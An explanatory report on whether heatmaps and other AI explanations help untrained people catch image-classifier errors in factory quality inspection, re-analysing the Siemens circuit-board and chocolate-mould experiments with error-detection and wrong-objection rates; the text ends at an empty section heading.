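# Can Explanations Help Non-Experts Catch AI Errors in Industrial Quality Inspection?

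## What does it mean to catch an AI error in quality inspection?

In visual quality inspection, a person or a machine looks at a manufactured part and decides whether it is good enough to go on. Many factories now use an image classifier, a program that has learned from example photographs to tell good products from defective ones, but keep a person to make the final decision and catch the classifier's mistakes. Explainable AI methods are meant to make those mistakes easier to notice by showing some of what the classifier's decision is based on, most often as a colour overlay on the photograph. An experienced inspector can compare the overlay with what they know about the product. It is much less clear whether the overlay helps someone who has never seen the product before.

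### One inspection step

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) copied a real inspection step from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, for an experiment with factory workers and untrained people. The worker sees a photograph of a circuit board on a screen, next to the classifier's quality score, which runs from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A score below 90 suggests a defect. The worker has about ten seconds to approve or reject each board, and may approve one with a low score or reject one with a high score.

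Some lines give the person less say. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes circuit-board lines where an inspection machine sends the boards it passes straight to the next process, and an operator re-checks only the boards it flags. The operator therefore cannot catch a defective board that the machine has passed.

Somebody had to choose the cut-off of 90. If the factory raises it to 95, more boards fall below it and get flagged as defective. This reduces AI misses (the classifier labels a defective part good) but increases AI false alarms (the classifier labels a good part defective). No cut-off can eliminate both kinds of error as long as some good parts score worse than some defective ones.

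The trade can be steep. The system in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) scores how far a piece of cloth departs from normal cloth, so here a high score is bad. A cut-off that only 1% of normal samples exceed would have flagged about 2 of the 229 good test images. The developers instead used a cut-off almost eight times lower. It caught all 20 defective images, and it flagged 49.3% of the good ones, which is about 113. (They picked the cut-off on the same images they tested it on, so the perfect catch is flattering.)

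Whether a factory should tolerate more misses or more false alarms depends on the consequences of each. An AI miss lets a defective part reach the next machine or the customer. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, contrast dangerous bacteria in food, where a miss can put someone in hospital, with a bubble in the paint. An AI false alarm wastes product or stops the line and, over time, makes staff trust the alarms less. If a second, more accurate inspection follows, a factory may prefer to let a few misses through to avoid rejecting good parts. If the product ships without another inspection, the factory will usually prefer false alarms.

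Pfab and Rothering give numerical requirements for a program that filters out false alarms before they reach the operator. It may let through at most 1% of the truly defective boards and must remove at least 40% of the needless re-checks. Among the cut-offs that meet the 1% limit, the best is the one that removes the most needless re-checks. A cut-off chosen for one factory does not transfer well to another. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) recommends resetting it using nuts from the actual production line, based on how many bad nuts are acceptable and how many nuts the staff can re-inspect. The usual benchmark score for these systems is little help because it summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. Deng (2026) points out in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* that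 this score does not show how many false alarms a factory will get at the cut-off it picks.

### What the person gets to see

A heatmap is a colour overlay marking the image regions that the AI treated as suspicious or important. A bounding box is a frame around the suspected spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used red frames on pictures of chocolate bars, partly because a frame does not cover the defect as a heatmap can.

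Concept-based explanations name or show the features the AI recognised, usually as a list. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose entries for hazelnuts include "uneven tone", "hole" and "visible ink". A written reason is a sentence or two of prose, typically from a language model that can also process images. Stropeni and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect what drove the decision. Similar-image explanations show other examples that the AI groups with the one being judged. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of a meal and saw four other plates that the AI had supposedly put in the same category.

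When the classifier correctly reports a defect, any mark on the image should be on the defect. In an AI false alarm, the mark is on an intact spot, and in an AI miss there is usually no mark. In a misplaced highlight, the AI is right that the part is defective but marks an intact area instead of the defect. When Deng ran three detectors on images with small point defects, the locations behind the alarm overlapped the real defect in only 230 of 378 alarms.

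### How an anomaly heatmap comes about

Heatmaps come in two types that look much the same. One type shows which parts of the image most influenced an ordinary classifier's decision, as estimated by a separate algorithm. The other, an anomaly heatmap, marks deviations from a faultless product. Senoner and colleagues used an anomaly heatmap, and many methods for making one don't need images of defects.

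PatchCore, a method from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), is easy to follow step by step. A neural network, already trained on other images, divides each photograph of a good part into small patches and describes every patch by a list of numbers. The software stores these lists in a memory bank M. When a new part arrives, the network describes its patches in the same way, and for each patch pᵢ the software finds the most similar stored patch m and measures the distance to it:

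dᵢ = min ‖pᵢ − m‖, over all m in M

A small distance means that the patch looks much like one from a good part. The software takes the largest distance in the image, corrects it for how unusual the nearest stored patch is, and uses the result as the score for the whole part. The cut-off applies to that score. To make the map, the software places each distance at its patch's position in the image, enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it. *Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) describes the same sequence for pictures of coal on a conveyor belt.

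Other methods measure the difference in other ways. Stropeni and colleagues train a second network to match the first on good parts only, and the map shows where the two networks' outputs differ. The pharmaceutical system in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) reconstructs each region of the image and scores how much the reconstruction differs from the photograph. It rejects a whole strip if any region fails. This lets fewer defective strips through but rejects more good ones, so the developers had to retune the cut-offs.

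All of these measure how unusual something is, but dust specks and lighting changes are unusual without being defects. So a person looking at a bright patch on a heatmap still has to work out what the patch is.

### Who counts as a non-expert

Catching an AI error takes knowledge, and "expert" can refer to at least three kinds of it. The first is knowledge of the product, such as what a good board looks like and which irregularities matter. The second is practice in inspecting, meaning the habit of searching an image quickly without skipping parts. The third is knowledge of machine learning, such as what a heatmap is and how classifiers tend to fail. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) similarly distinguishes knowledge of machine learning, of the domain the data come from, and of the setting in which people encounter the system.

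People often have some of these three kinds of expertise without the others. The Siemens workers knew their circuit boards well, but most such workers have never used explanation methods. A computer-vision engineer may understand those methods but know little about circuit boards. A textile inspector in the first week at an electronics plant has experience with inspection but doesn't yet know the product.

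A non-expert, or lay user, here means a person without training in the product or the inspection task, however much they know about AI. The engineer is therefore a non-expert and the Siemens worker is not. A short briefing before an experiment does not count as training, so Müller and colleagues' participants, who came from a university pool, are still non-experts even though they were shown an intact chocolate mould and enlarged pictures of six kinds of fault. Most research on how people use AI advice involves non-experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had used lay people or crowd workers, though mostly on tasks very different from factory work.

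### Counting caught errors

Two rates describe how well someone oversees a classifier. The error detection rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person overrules. The wrong objection rate, w, is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the person overrules. Raees and Papangelis describe the same behaviour in terms of reliance, calling it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. A high c is of little use without a low w, since a person who overrules every decision catches all the AI's errors.

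In everyday English, a worker who rejects a good board can also be said to raise a false alarm. Müller and colleagues use "miss" and "false alarm" only for the AI's errors. They call it an omission error when a person passes a defective part and a commission error when a person rejects a good one. This report also uses "AI miss" and "AI false alarm" only for the classifier's errors. "False positive" is even more confusing because authors disagree on what a positive is. Pfab and Rothering count a defective board as a positive, so their false positive is a good board that was rejected, while Senoner and colleagues count a faultless board as a positive, so theirs is a defective board that was approved.

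With e for the AI's error rate, the share of a person's objections that are right is

e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·w)

The numerator counts the AI errors the person overrules, and the denominator is that count plus the correct AI decisions the person overrules by mistake. In an invented batch of 1,000 parts, 100 are defective. The classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, so its error rate, e, is 5%.

| What the AI did | Parts | Overruled by the person |
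|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good part (correct) | 860 | 36 |
| Rejected a defective part (correct) | 90 | 2 |
| Rejected a good part (AI false alarm) | 40 | 30 |
| Accepted a defective part (AI miss) | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73 |

This person overrules 35 of the 50 wrong decisions, so c is 70%, and 38 of the 950 correct ones, so w is 4%. Only 35 of the 73 objections are right, or 48%, and the batch ends up with 53 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the AI alone. An overseer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the objections are right. Lowering w raises that share more than raising c does, because w applies to many more parts. Catching all 50 errors with w still at 4% would bring the share to 57%, while halving w and still catching 35 errors would bring it to 65%. For the same c and w, the share falls as AI errors become rarer, which matters on lines where almost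 every part is good.

The formula also fits real behaviour. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of all cases, and were right to do so in 9.7% and wrong in 20.8%. They therefore caught about 39% of the AI's errors (c) and rejected about 28% of its correct advice (w). Of their objections, 32% were right, compared with the 25% expected from objecting at random.

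### Why other measures will not do

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the most common measure in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In a factory its first weakness is that most parts are good. Of the 200 boards in the Siemens task 172 were faultless, so a worker who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time and found nothing. Senoner and colleagues therefore report two other figures. The defect detection rate is the share of defective parts that the person, or the AI alone, rejects. Balanced accuracy averages that with the share of good parts accepted:

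balanced accuracy = ½ × (good parts accepted / all good parts + defective parts rejected / all defective parts)

Approving everything gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the invented batch, the person's objections lower plain accuracy from 95.0% to 94.7% but raise the defect detection rate from 90% to 93% and balanced accuracy from 92.8% to 93.9%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a missed defect costs.

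Balanced accuracy still describes only the final decisions, and a person can improve those just by agreeing more often with a good classifier. Mishra and colleagues saw something close to this. One group got only the AI's verdict on each car; another also got separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with written explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% in the plain group and 66.9% in the other. The error detection rate, however, was lower with the extra information, 35.4% against 43.8%. A test across all four groups in the experiment could not confirm that fall, but there was certainly no sign of people getting better at spotting errors. They followed the AI more, and it was right three times out of four. (Following it every time would have earned 75%.)

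Groups with equal accuracy can also make different errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked school leavers to judge AI answers to hard exam problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People who read the AI's full working and people who read arguments for and against the answer were both right 60.4% of the time. But those who read the working accepted 54% of the wrong answers, while those who read the arguments accepted 47% and rejected more of the correct ones. An inspection manager would want to know how often inspectors make each kind of error, as well as their overall accuracy.

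Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than measuring whether they catch errors, but their answers can be misleading. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most people trusted the AI more when it came with a list of ingredients than with similar images, and most found the list more helpful. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the images. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with prose explanations. Readers called one-sided arguments for the AI's answer helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other explanation in the study. These readers also accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than any other group. With 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a high rating clearly did not mean that people were catching the errors.

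## Do heatmaps help untrained people as much as factory workers?

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues gave their circuit-board task to workers at the Siemens factory and, eleven days later, to people recruited online. Both groups judged the same 200 photographs with the same quality scores, and randomly chosen participants in each group also saw a heatmap. Their paper, published in December 2024, therefore allows an unusually direct comparison of trained and untrained people on an industrial task. The heatmap improved both groups' performance by about the same number of percentage points. But the untrained people did worse than the workers without it, and even with it they made about twice as many mistakes as the classifier would have made on its own.

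### Forty-eight factory workers

The photographs showed four types of circuit board, with 43 faultless and 7 defective boards of each type, so 28 of the 200 boards were defective. On the defective boards, a component was missing, wrong, faulty or facing the wrong way. The researchers counted all faults as equally bad, as Siemens does. The workers saw a photograph of a faultless board next to each one for comparison, as is normal at the factory. They had 35 minutes for the whole set and could not return to a board after submitting a decision.

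The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Of these, 22 saw only the score and 26 saw the score and a heatmap. Both groups knew that the AI could be wrong, but the researchers did not tell them how often.

The classifier was simple and learned only from faultless boards, using 200 other photographs, 50 of each type. For each new board, it calculated how closely the photograph matched the faultless ones using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures. The quality score was this similarity, rescaled. The heatmap showed where the board differed from a faultless one (yellow, orange and red) and where it matched (blue).

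Workers with the heatmap reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, against 88.6% for workers with only the score, a gain of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Their defect detection rate was 93.0% against 82.0%, a gain of 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). They overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, against 86.4%, and followed 98.6% of its correct decisions, against 93.5%. Average decision time was about the same, at 4.9 seconds with the heatmap and 5.0 without. Balanced accuracy also varied less from person to person among workers with the heatmap.

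### Five AI errors per person

The error detection rates of 86.4% and 96.9% are based on only five AI errors. According to the supplement to Senoner and colleagues' preprint, the classifier, with the cut-off at 90, accepted 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones. It therefore made three false alarms and two misses. Every worker saw the same five misclassified boards, so one person's error detection rate could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

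The percentages imply that the 22 workers with only the score caught an AI error in 95 of 110 chances, and the 26 workers with the heatmap did so in 126 of 130. That is 4.3 errors per worker without the heatmap and 4.8 with it, so the heatmap helped the average worker catch half an error more.

Wrong objections fell much further. The classifier was right about 195 boards. Workers with only the score overruled it on 6.5% of these, or 12.7 boards each, and workers with the heatmap on 1.4%, or 2.7 boards each. Including the AI errors they missed, workers made 13.4 wrong decisions each without the heatmap and 2.9 with it. Fewer wrong objections account for about 10 of the 10.5 difference.

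This count treats every mistake as equally serious, and a factory may care more about defective boards that get approved. The result is similar for those boards. The paper does not split the caught errors into misses and false alarms, but its totals limit how many misses there could be. Workers with only the score approved 5.0 defective boards on average and left 0.7 AI errors uncaught, so the classifier can have missed at most 0.7 of those boards. It had correctly flagged the other 4.3 or more, and the workers approved them anyway. Workers with the heatmap approved 2.0 defective boards, so they found about 3.1 more defects than the other group. The classifier had already flagged at least 2.4 of those. By the same reasoning, catching more AI errors can explain at most 1.2 of the 7.7 points gained in balanced accuracy.

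The heatmap mainly kept these workers from overruling the classifier when it was right. They also caught more AI errors with it, but they caught most of them even without it.

### The same boards with untrained people

Senoner and colleagues recruited the second group on Amazon MTurk, a website where people do small paid jobs online. They used the circuit boards for this group because a board without defects always looks the same, so someone who knows nothing about electronics can still check a board against the reference photograph. The participants lived in the United States, and clients had approved more than 95% of their earlier work. They earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how many defects they labelled correctly, whereas the Siemens workers received only their normal wages.

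Of the 430 people in the final sample, 151 saw only the score, and 137 saw the score and the heatmap. The other 142 worked without AI, using only the reference photograph. The factory experiment had no group without AI.

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 87.6%, a gain of 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7). It raised the defect detection rate from 66.4% to 77.7%, a gain of 11.3 points (4.8 to 17.7). Decision times again hardly differed, at 4.6 seconds without the heatmap and 4.5 with it.

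People with the heatmap also caught more of the AI's errors, overruling 79.1% of them (542 of 685), compared with 65.8% (497 of 755) for people with only the score. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 19 percentage points for this difference. The wrong objection rate was also lower with the heatmap, at 4.8% compared with 7.1%. The table compares all the groups, and its last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

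| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Defect detection rate | AI errors caught, of 5 | Correct AI decisions overruled, of 195 | Wrong decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – | 5 |
| Workers, score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 4.3 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Untrained, no AI | 72.4% | 53.6% | – | – | 28 |
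| Untrained, score only | 81.4% | 66.4% | 3.3 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Untrained, score and heatmap | 87.6% | 77.7% | 4.0 | 9.4 | 10.4 |

The untrained people's 65.8% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who approved every board without inspecting it would catch 60% of the AI's errors by overruling all three of its false alarms. That person would also approve the 26 defects that the classifier had found. The participants were certainly not approving everything, but a group that leaned towards approving boards could catch most of the false alarms and still do badly on the two misses.

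It is also risky to generalise from five boards. The 288 people who saw the score, with or without a heatmap, are enough to measure how such people handle these five errors, but not how they would handle others. A rise of 66 points on one board and no change on the other four would produce the same 13-point average gain. If that board happened to suit a heatmap, for example because the classifier had reacted to an obvious speck of dust, the gain on the next five errors could be much smaller.

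### Is 6.3 points less than 7.7?

Senoner and colleagues describe the effect on balanced accuracy as "slightly smaller" in the untrained group. Their numbers are too imprecise to show that. The two gains have standard errors of 2.18 and 1.73 points, and since the groups are independent, the difference between the gains can be tested directly:

z = (7.65 − 6.25) / √(2.18² + 1.73²) = 1.40 / 2.78 ≈ 0.5

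A value of 0.5 could easily arise by chance (P is about 0.6). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the untrained group to 7 points in favour of the workers. The gains in defect detection are almost the same, at 11.0 and 11.3 points.

However, the failure to find a difference is only weak evidence that none exists. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the comparison could have reliably detected only a difference of nearly 8 points or more, which is larger than either group's gain. The heatmap could have helped the workers twice as much as the untrained people, or somewhat less, and the experiment might well have missed it.

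One worker can account for most of the gap between the factory workers' gain and the untrained group's. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to exclude anyone whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their group's average, which removed one worker from the heatmap group. Including that worker lowers the factory workers' gain from 7.7 to 6.3 points. The corresponding figure for the untrained group is 5.9. The change in the averages implies that this worker rejected only about 8 of the 28 defective boards, even with the heatmap.

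The same gain in points can mean more help for the workers, because they had less room to improve. They started at 88.6% balanced accuracy, so they could gain at most 11.4 points, and they gained two thirds of that. The untrained people gained one third of a possible 18.6 points. The difference is larger for the number of wrong decisions, which fell by 78% among the workers and 33% among the untrained people.

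Whether the heatmap helped the two groups equally therefore depends on the measure. For a factory that wants to know how many mistakes will be left, the proportions and the final levels matter most, and by those measures the same heatmap helped untrained people much less.

Untrained people with the heatmap had about the same balanced accuracy as experienced workers without it (87.6% against 88.6%). The untrained people made fewer wrong decisions in total (10.4 against 13.4), but they missed more defects (6.2 against 5.0) and caught slightly fewer AI errors. When both groups had the heatmap, the workers' balanced accuracy was still 8.7 points higher.

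Experience may not explain all of the gap between the factory workers and the untrained participants. The Siemens workers used identical computers in their own factory, whereas the others worked online and for different pay. The study randomly assigned who got a heatmap within each group, but not who belonged to which group. The evidence that heatmaps helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for differences between the two groups.

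Without the heatmap, factory workers and untrained people overruled the classifier's correct decisions about equally often, on 6.5% and 7.1% of boards respectively. With it, the rates were 1.4% and 4.8%. A worker who looks at the marked spot may recognise a real fault at once, while an untrained person still has to decide whether the spot looks wrong. But the workers' larger fall is uncertain, since its standard error is about 2 points.

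### Compared with the classifier alone

The classifier made five wrong decisions in 200, an error rate of 2.5%. Of the four groups that worked with it, only the workers with the heatmap did better. They made 2.9 wrong decisions on average, and 19 of the 26 outperformed the classifier. Workers with only the score averaged 13.4, so their intervention more than doubled the number of mistakes.

Even the workers in the successful group approved an average of 2.0 defective boards, the same number as the classifier alone. They caught nearly all of the defects the classifier missed, but they approved about as many that it had correctly flagged. They did better only on good boards, wrongly rejecting fewer than one on average, compared with three for the classifier. This reduces scrap, but it doesn't help a factory that mainly needs to keep defective boards from reaching customers.

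Untrained people with the heatmap approved more defective boards than the classifier (6.2 versus two) and rejected more good ones (about four versus three). At least 5.2 of the defective boards they approved scored below 90, so they overruled the classifier on one in five of the defects it had found. It would be useful to know how often the bright area on those boards lay on the actual fault. If it usually did, these people looked at the defect and did not recognise it; otherwise, the heatmap may have led them to think there was no defect.

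The heatmap raised the share of correct objections to the AI from 25% to 64% among factory workers, but only from 19% to 30% among untrained people. 30% is still well below the 50% needed for objections to reduce the number of mistakes.

This verdict depends heavily on how good the classifier was. For given error detection and wrong objection rates, c and w, the person starts to help once the AI's error rate exceeds

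w / (c + w)

This break-even point is an AI error rate of 9.7% for untrained people with only the score, and the heatmap lowers it to 5.7%. For workers, the heatmap lowers it from 7.0% to 1.4%, below the classifier's actual error rate of 2.5%. An untrained person with a heatmap might therefore improve on a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time. That assumes the two rates would stay the same with a worse classifier, which nobody tested here. A worse classifier would probably produce worse heatmaps, and people might trust it less.

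The participants did not know that the classifier was right 97.5% of the time. If they had known, they might have disagreed with it less often, with or without a heatmap. A factory could easily give its inspectors this figure, and the experiment cannot show how much of the heatmap's benefit would then remain.

The untrained people also didn't seem to realise how much worse they were doing. When asked afterwards to rate their success from 1 to 7, those with the heatmap gave themselves 5.87 on average. The workers with the heatmap gave themselves 5.81, although they had made less than a third as many mistakes. In both groups, people who had seen the heatmap also rated the AI's performance higher than people who had seen only the score, even though the scores they saw were identical.

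Later research with one of these heatmaps has measured only opinions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed it to 128 people online, once on its own and once with an explanation written by a language model. (Feuerriegel also worked on the Siemens experiment.) With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.53 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise among the seven examples in the study. Trust in the prediction also rose. The text described how to read the colours, but it also included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection to 93.0%, which gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they don't understand it. Nobody had to accept or reject a board, so the study doesn't show whether the added text would help people catch an error.

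### Does the heatmap add information?

The only difference between the two conditions in each group was the heatmap, which Senoner and colleagues stress "does not provide more information from an AI perspective". This is right in the sense that the score is the same with and without the heatmap, so the classifier makes the same five errors. If people do better with the heatmap, the reason cannot be a more accurate classifier.

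For the person at the screen, though, the heatmap adds a location, which a score cannot contain. Two boards could both score 80, for example, even if one heatmap is blue except for a bright patch on a connector and the other glows faintly all over because the lamp was dimmer that day. The first board probably has a fault and the second probably does not. The photographs have about two million pixels each, and people spent about five seconds on a board, so knowing where to look first helps a lot. The paper acknowledges this when it says that heatmaps give domain experts "rich additional information".

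Showing the location of a possible defect might even help people catch defects the AI misses. A score for the whole photograph can stay above 90 when one small component is missing, because nearly everything else on the board matches. The heatmap may still show a bright spot where the component should be, so a person who followed the heatmap and ignored the score could catch the defect.

People who saw only the score had no insight into why the classifier had given it and no hint about where to look. The heatmap supplied both. The gain could come entirely from the hint, since any highlight draws attention. Separating the two effects would take another group that saw a plain marker on the suspicious spot, not presented as an explanation. The distinction may not matter much to a factory manager as long as the heatmap works, but it matters for the broader claim that people catch errors by checking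 the AI's reasoning, which this design cannot establish.

### Tests, exclusions and commercial interests

The researchers compared overrule rates using one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. Two-sided tests would make little difference to the conclusions, since doubling the P-values to make them two-sided gives 0.014 for the AI errors that workers overruled, 0.022 for the correct decisions they followed, and 0.018 for the correct decisions that untrained people followed. The confidence intervals for balanced accuracy and defect detection are already two-sided.

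The exclusions weaken the random assignment a little, because the two groups lost different numbers of people. Of the 56 workers who took part, 28 were in each condition. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time, five of whom had only the score. They also excluded one worker who approved every board and the heatmap user who did so badly. In total, the score-only group lost six people and the heatmap group lost two. Senoner and colleagues repeated the analysis with other combinations of the exclusion rules. The gain in balanced accuracy is statistically significant in every combination, and it is 8.1 points with all 56 workers included. The gain in defect detection is not significant in one case, when only the worker with the very poor result is put back, which lowers it from 11.0 points to 8.6.

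Of the 861 people who started the online experiment, 117 gave up, 152 failed the tutorial, 92 ran out of time, 69 approved every board and one had an exceptionally poor result, which left about half in the sample. The gain is 6.3 points when everyone in the two AI conditions who finished late, rejected nothing or did exceptionally badly is included, so those exclusions did not create the effect. But the exclusions probably raised the scores themselves, because the people behind the 79.1% had all passed a tutorial, kept to the time limit and rejected at least one board. A factory's new recruits may be more motivated than people doing an online job for a few dollars, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

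Three of the paper's five authors also have a commercial interest in the technique because they founded EthonAI, a Zurich company that the published paper gives as a present address. According to Siemens' *When machines understand their own mistakes*, Senoner and Kratzwald founded it out of their doctoral work with Siemens, which became one of its first customers. Startupticker.ch's *CHF 1.2 million to bring AI-powered quality management to manufacturing* lists Netland as a third founder. EthonAI's software looks for visual defects and can show colour-coded heatmaps, and eight Siemens factories use the company's technology. The preprint discloses that Netland received funding from Siemens, "without competing interest", and states that the funders had no control over the design, analysis or reporting.

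None of this makes the numbers wrong. The researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules beforehand, published their code and reported the analyses that gave weaker results. The published figures are also consistent. For each group, the overrule rate, defect detection rate and balanced accuracy imply nearly the same number of mistakes. Still, the company sells what the experiment found to work, and the factory belonged to a customer. A repeat by people with no stake in the result, using more than five AI errors, would add a good deal to the evidence.

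### Radiologists caught no more errors

The third experiment in the paper suggests that heatmaps may not all help equally, even when experts use them. In 2024, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw a score, and 52 also saw a heatmap. This heatmap marked what had most influenced the classifier, not deviations from a normal image.

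Balanced accuracy was again higher with the heatmap, at 83.8% compared with 79.1% for the score alone. But the radiologists with the heatmap overruled fewer of the AI's errors, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. The classifier had again made five errors, three false alarms and two misses, so the radiologists caught 2.5 on average with the heatmap and 2.9 without. They also followed more of the AI's correct decisions with the heatmap, 82.1% compared with 72.4%, which means about four fewer wrong objections per radiologist. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions.

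The paper reports no statistical test of the fall from 57.7% to 50.8%, and with only five errors per person, the fall could be due to chance. There is no sign of an improvement. The radiologists overlooked few lesions, so most of the AI errors they accepted must have been false alarms. On average, those with the heatmap accepted at least 1.8 of the three false alarms.

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers, found that heatmaps can improve people's performance but often make no difference or even do harm.

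## Which AI errors do untrained people catch, and which do they miss?

The Siemens classifier made only five errors, too few to show whether untrained people catch false alarms more easily than misses. Müller and colleagues designed their two chocolate-factory experiments to compare these two kinds of error. They made up the AI's decisions so that every participant saw as many false alarms as misses, both with and without an explanation. Participants caught more than 90% of the false alarms but only between half and three quarters of the misses, and highlighting the suspected fault did not significantly change either figure. The highlights had a much larger effect when the AI had correctly reported a defect. Participants nearly always agreed with the AI if the highlight was on the defect, but if it was somewhere else, they often let the defective chocolate through, more than half the time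 in the harder experiment.

### Eighty-one bars in five seconds

Each experiment had 30 participants with an average age of 25, who received course credit or €8 an hour. They looked at photographs of a chocolate mould with 81 bars in three rows, and decided whether to discard the mould or let it pass. A defective mould had one small fault on one bar. For a second and a half before each photograph, they saw a message that "Machine Learning" had found the chocolate faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to answer, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

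Each participant inspected one block of moulds with black-box AI, which gave only a message, and one block with highlights, where a red frame also marked a spot on the mould whenever the AI reported a fault. Nobody told the participants how often the messages or frames were wrong. Two thirds of the moulds were defective, far more than on most production lines.

The first experiment used six kinds of fault that varied in difficulty. People made errors on 4% of the moulds with air bubbles or stray nuts and on 45% of those with fractures. The lighting also varied across the mould. For the second experiment, the researchers kept only the fractures and copied a single bar into all 81 positions, so that every intact bar looked the same. They also removed the option to view a picture of a faultless mould. They replaced four participants, one of whom had fallen asleep and two of whom could hardly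 see the fractures, so the results describe people who could see the defect.

### Why the researchers made up the AI

Researchers can't choose which errors a real classifier makes. It also tends to miss faint or unusual defects, which people may find hard to see too, so a low catch rate for misses could simply reflect difficult images. By inventing the AI's decisions, the researchers could spread the kinds of fault evenly across right and wrong decisions and include enough misplaced highlights to study. Misplaced highlights are hard to produce on demand with a real system because they can come from the explanation method even when the classifier has made the right decision for the right reason.

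For every mould that one participant saw with a highlight frame, another participant saw the same mould without one, with the same fault in the same place and at the same point in the block. In the black-box block, the moulds reserved for misplaced highlights looked like any other defect that the AI had reported correctly, so they show how people would have done without the wrong frame.

Real classifiers often fail in patterns, for example on one type of part or under one lamp, and an attentive person can learn those patterns. The errors here were random, so there were no such patterns to learn.

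### Error rates for each kind of decision

The table gives the percentage of moulds that people judged wrongly. The second column shows how many moulds of each kind a block contained in the first and second experiments.

| What the AI did | Moulds per block | Exp. 1, black-box | Exp. 1, highlights | Exp. 2, black-box | Exp. 2, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real defect, highlight on the defect | 42 / 70 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
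| Reported a real defect, misplaced highlight | 9 / 15 | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Accepted a defective mould (AI miss) | 9 / 15 | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Accepted a good mould | 21 / 35 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a defect in a good mould (AI false alarm) | 9 / 15 | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, in both experiments.

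The highlights did not help people catch AI errors in either experiment. The error detection rate, which can be calculated because the AI made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, was 84.4% with black-box AI and 83.0% with highlights in the first experiment, and 73.7% and 71.2% in the second. However, the highlights reduced the wrong objection rate from 14.0% to 6.7% in the first experiment and from 23.6% to 8.5% in the second. At Siemens, the heatmap also prevented many wrong objections, but it raised the untrained people's error detection rate as well.

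Explanations made people faster, but they improved accuracy when the AI was right. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would improve when the AI was wrong and speed when it was right, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, the German Research Foundation's (DFG) description of the project. Müller later found the same tendency in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, which included only studies with real AI systems. In tasks where people had to judge the image itself, heatmaps usually helped only when the AI's decision was correct.

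Participants with highlights still did better than the AI would have done alone. The AI misjudged 20% of the moulds, while in the second experiment people with highlights misjudged 12.5% and people with black-box AI misjudged 24.3%. The untrained people in the Siemens experiment did worse than the AI alone, but their classifier made far fewer errors for them to correct. In the chocolate task, the improvement came from accepting good chocolate that the AI had wrongly rejected. People with highlights let through about 17 of every 100 defective moulds in the second experiment, compared with 15 for the AI.

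### Why false alarms are easier to catch than misses

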